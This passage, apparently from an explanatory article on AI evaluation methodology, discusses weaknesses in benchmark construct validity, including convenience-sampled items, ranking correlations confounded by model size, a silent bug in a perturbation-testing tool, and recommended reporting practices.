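| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Took all their items from whatever data was easily available | 12.3% |
| Took some of their items that way | a further 27.0% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested. The figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

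Taking questions from a convenient source can distort a test without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths problems, but see less support for using it to measure logical reasoning in general. Concluding from accuracy on SICK that a model understands negation similarly goes further than the score supports.

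Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, their rankings should be similar, and more similar to each other than to the ranking from a benchmark of knowledge. But for benchmarks of capabilities, rankings often agreed about as well across different abilities as within one. Accuracy on BBQ, a measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other benchmarks of bias.

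Because larger models tend to do better at everything, the rankings on the reasoning and knowledge benchmarks would agree even if the benchmarks measured different abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that standard statistical methods for extracting underlying capabilities from benchmark scores often produce little more than a proxy for model size. The thesis proposes a statistical model that accounts for size separately, and its estimates predicted scores on new benchmarks better than the earlier methods did. For a single linguistic property, though, paired items are more direct evidence than a correlation across models.

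Tests with edited items need checking too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own software for testing whether small changes to a question alter a model's answer. On two benchmarks, one of the formatting edits never changed the text the model received, so the "edited" prompts were identical to the originals. The model would have looked perfectly stable, and readers could not have detected the mistake from the published numbers. The study covers only two small models, but anyone who scores contrast pairs could make the same error.

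Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers report:

- a precise definition of what the benchmark measures, and what it leaves out
- how they chose the items, and why those items represent the task
- the number of items and the uncertainty of each score
- checks for contamination, with some items kept private for later testing
- an analysis of the errors, including whether they come from something other than the target ability
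- the reasons for thinking that the task measures the ability at all.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds that authors should state what a score is meant to show before treating a difference in scores as a difference in ability. For a test of negation, the claim might be that a model handles "not" in short English sentence pairs. Authors would then report the share of contrast pairs with both answers right and the margin of error, which is about six percentage points either way for a score of 90% on 100 pairs. They should also report the best known heuristic's score on the same pairs, because readers need it to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio.
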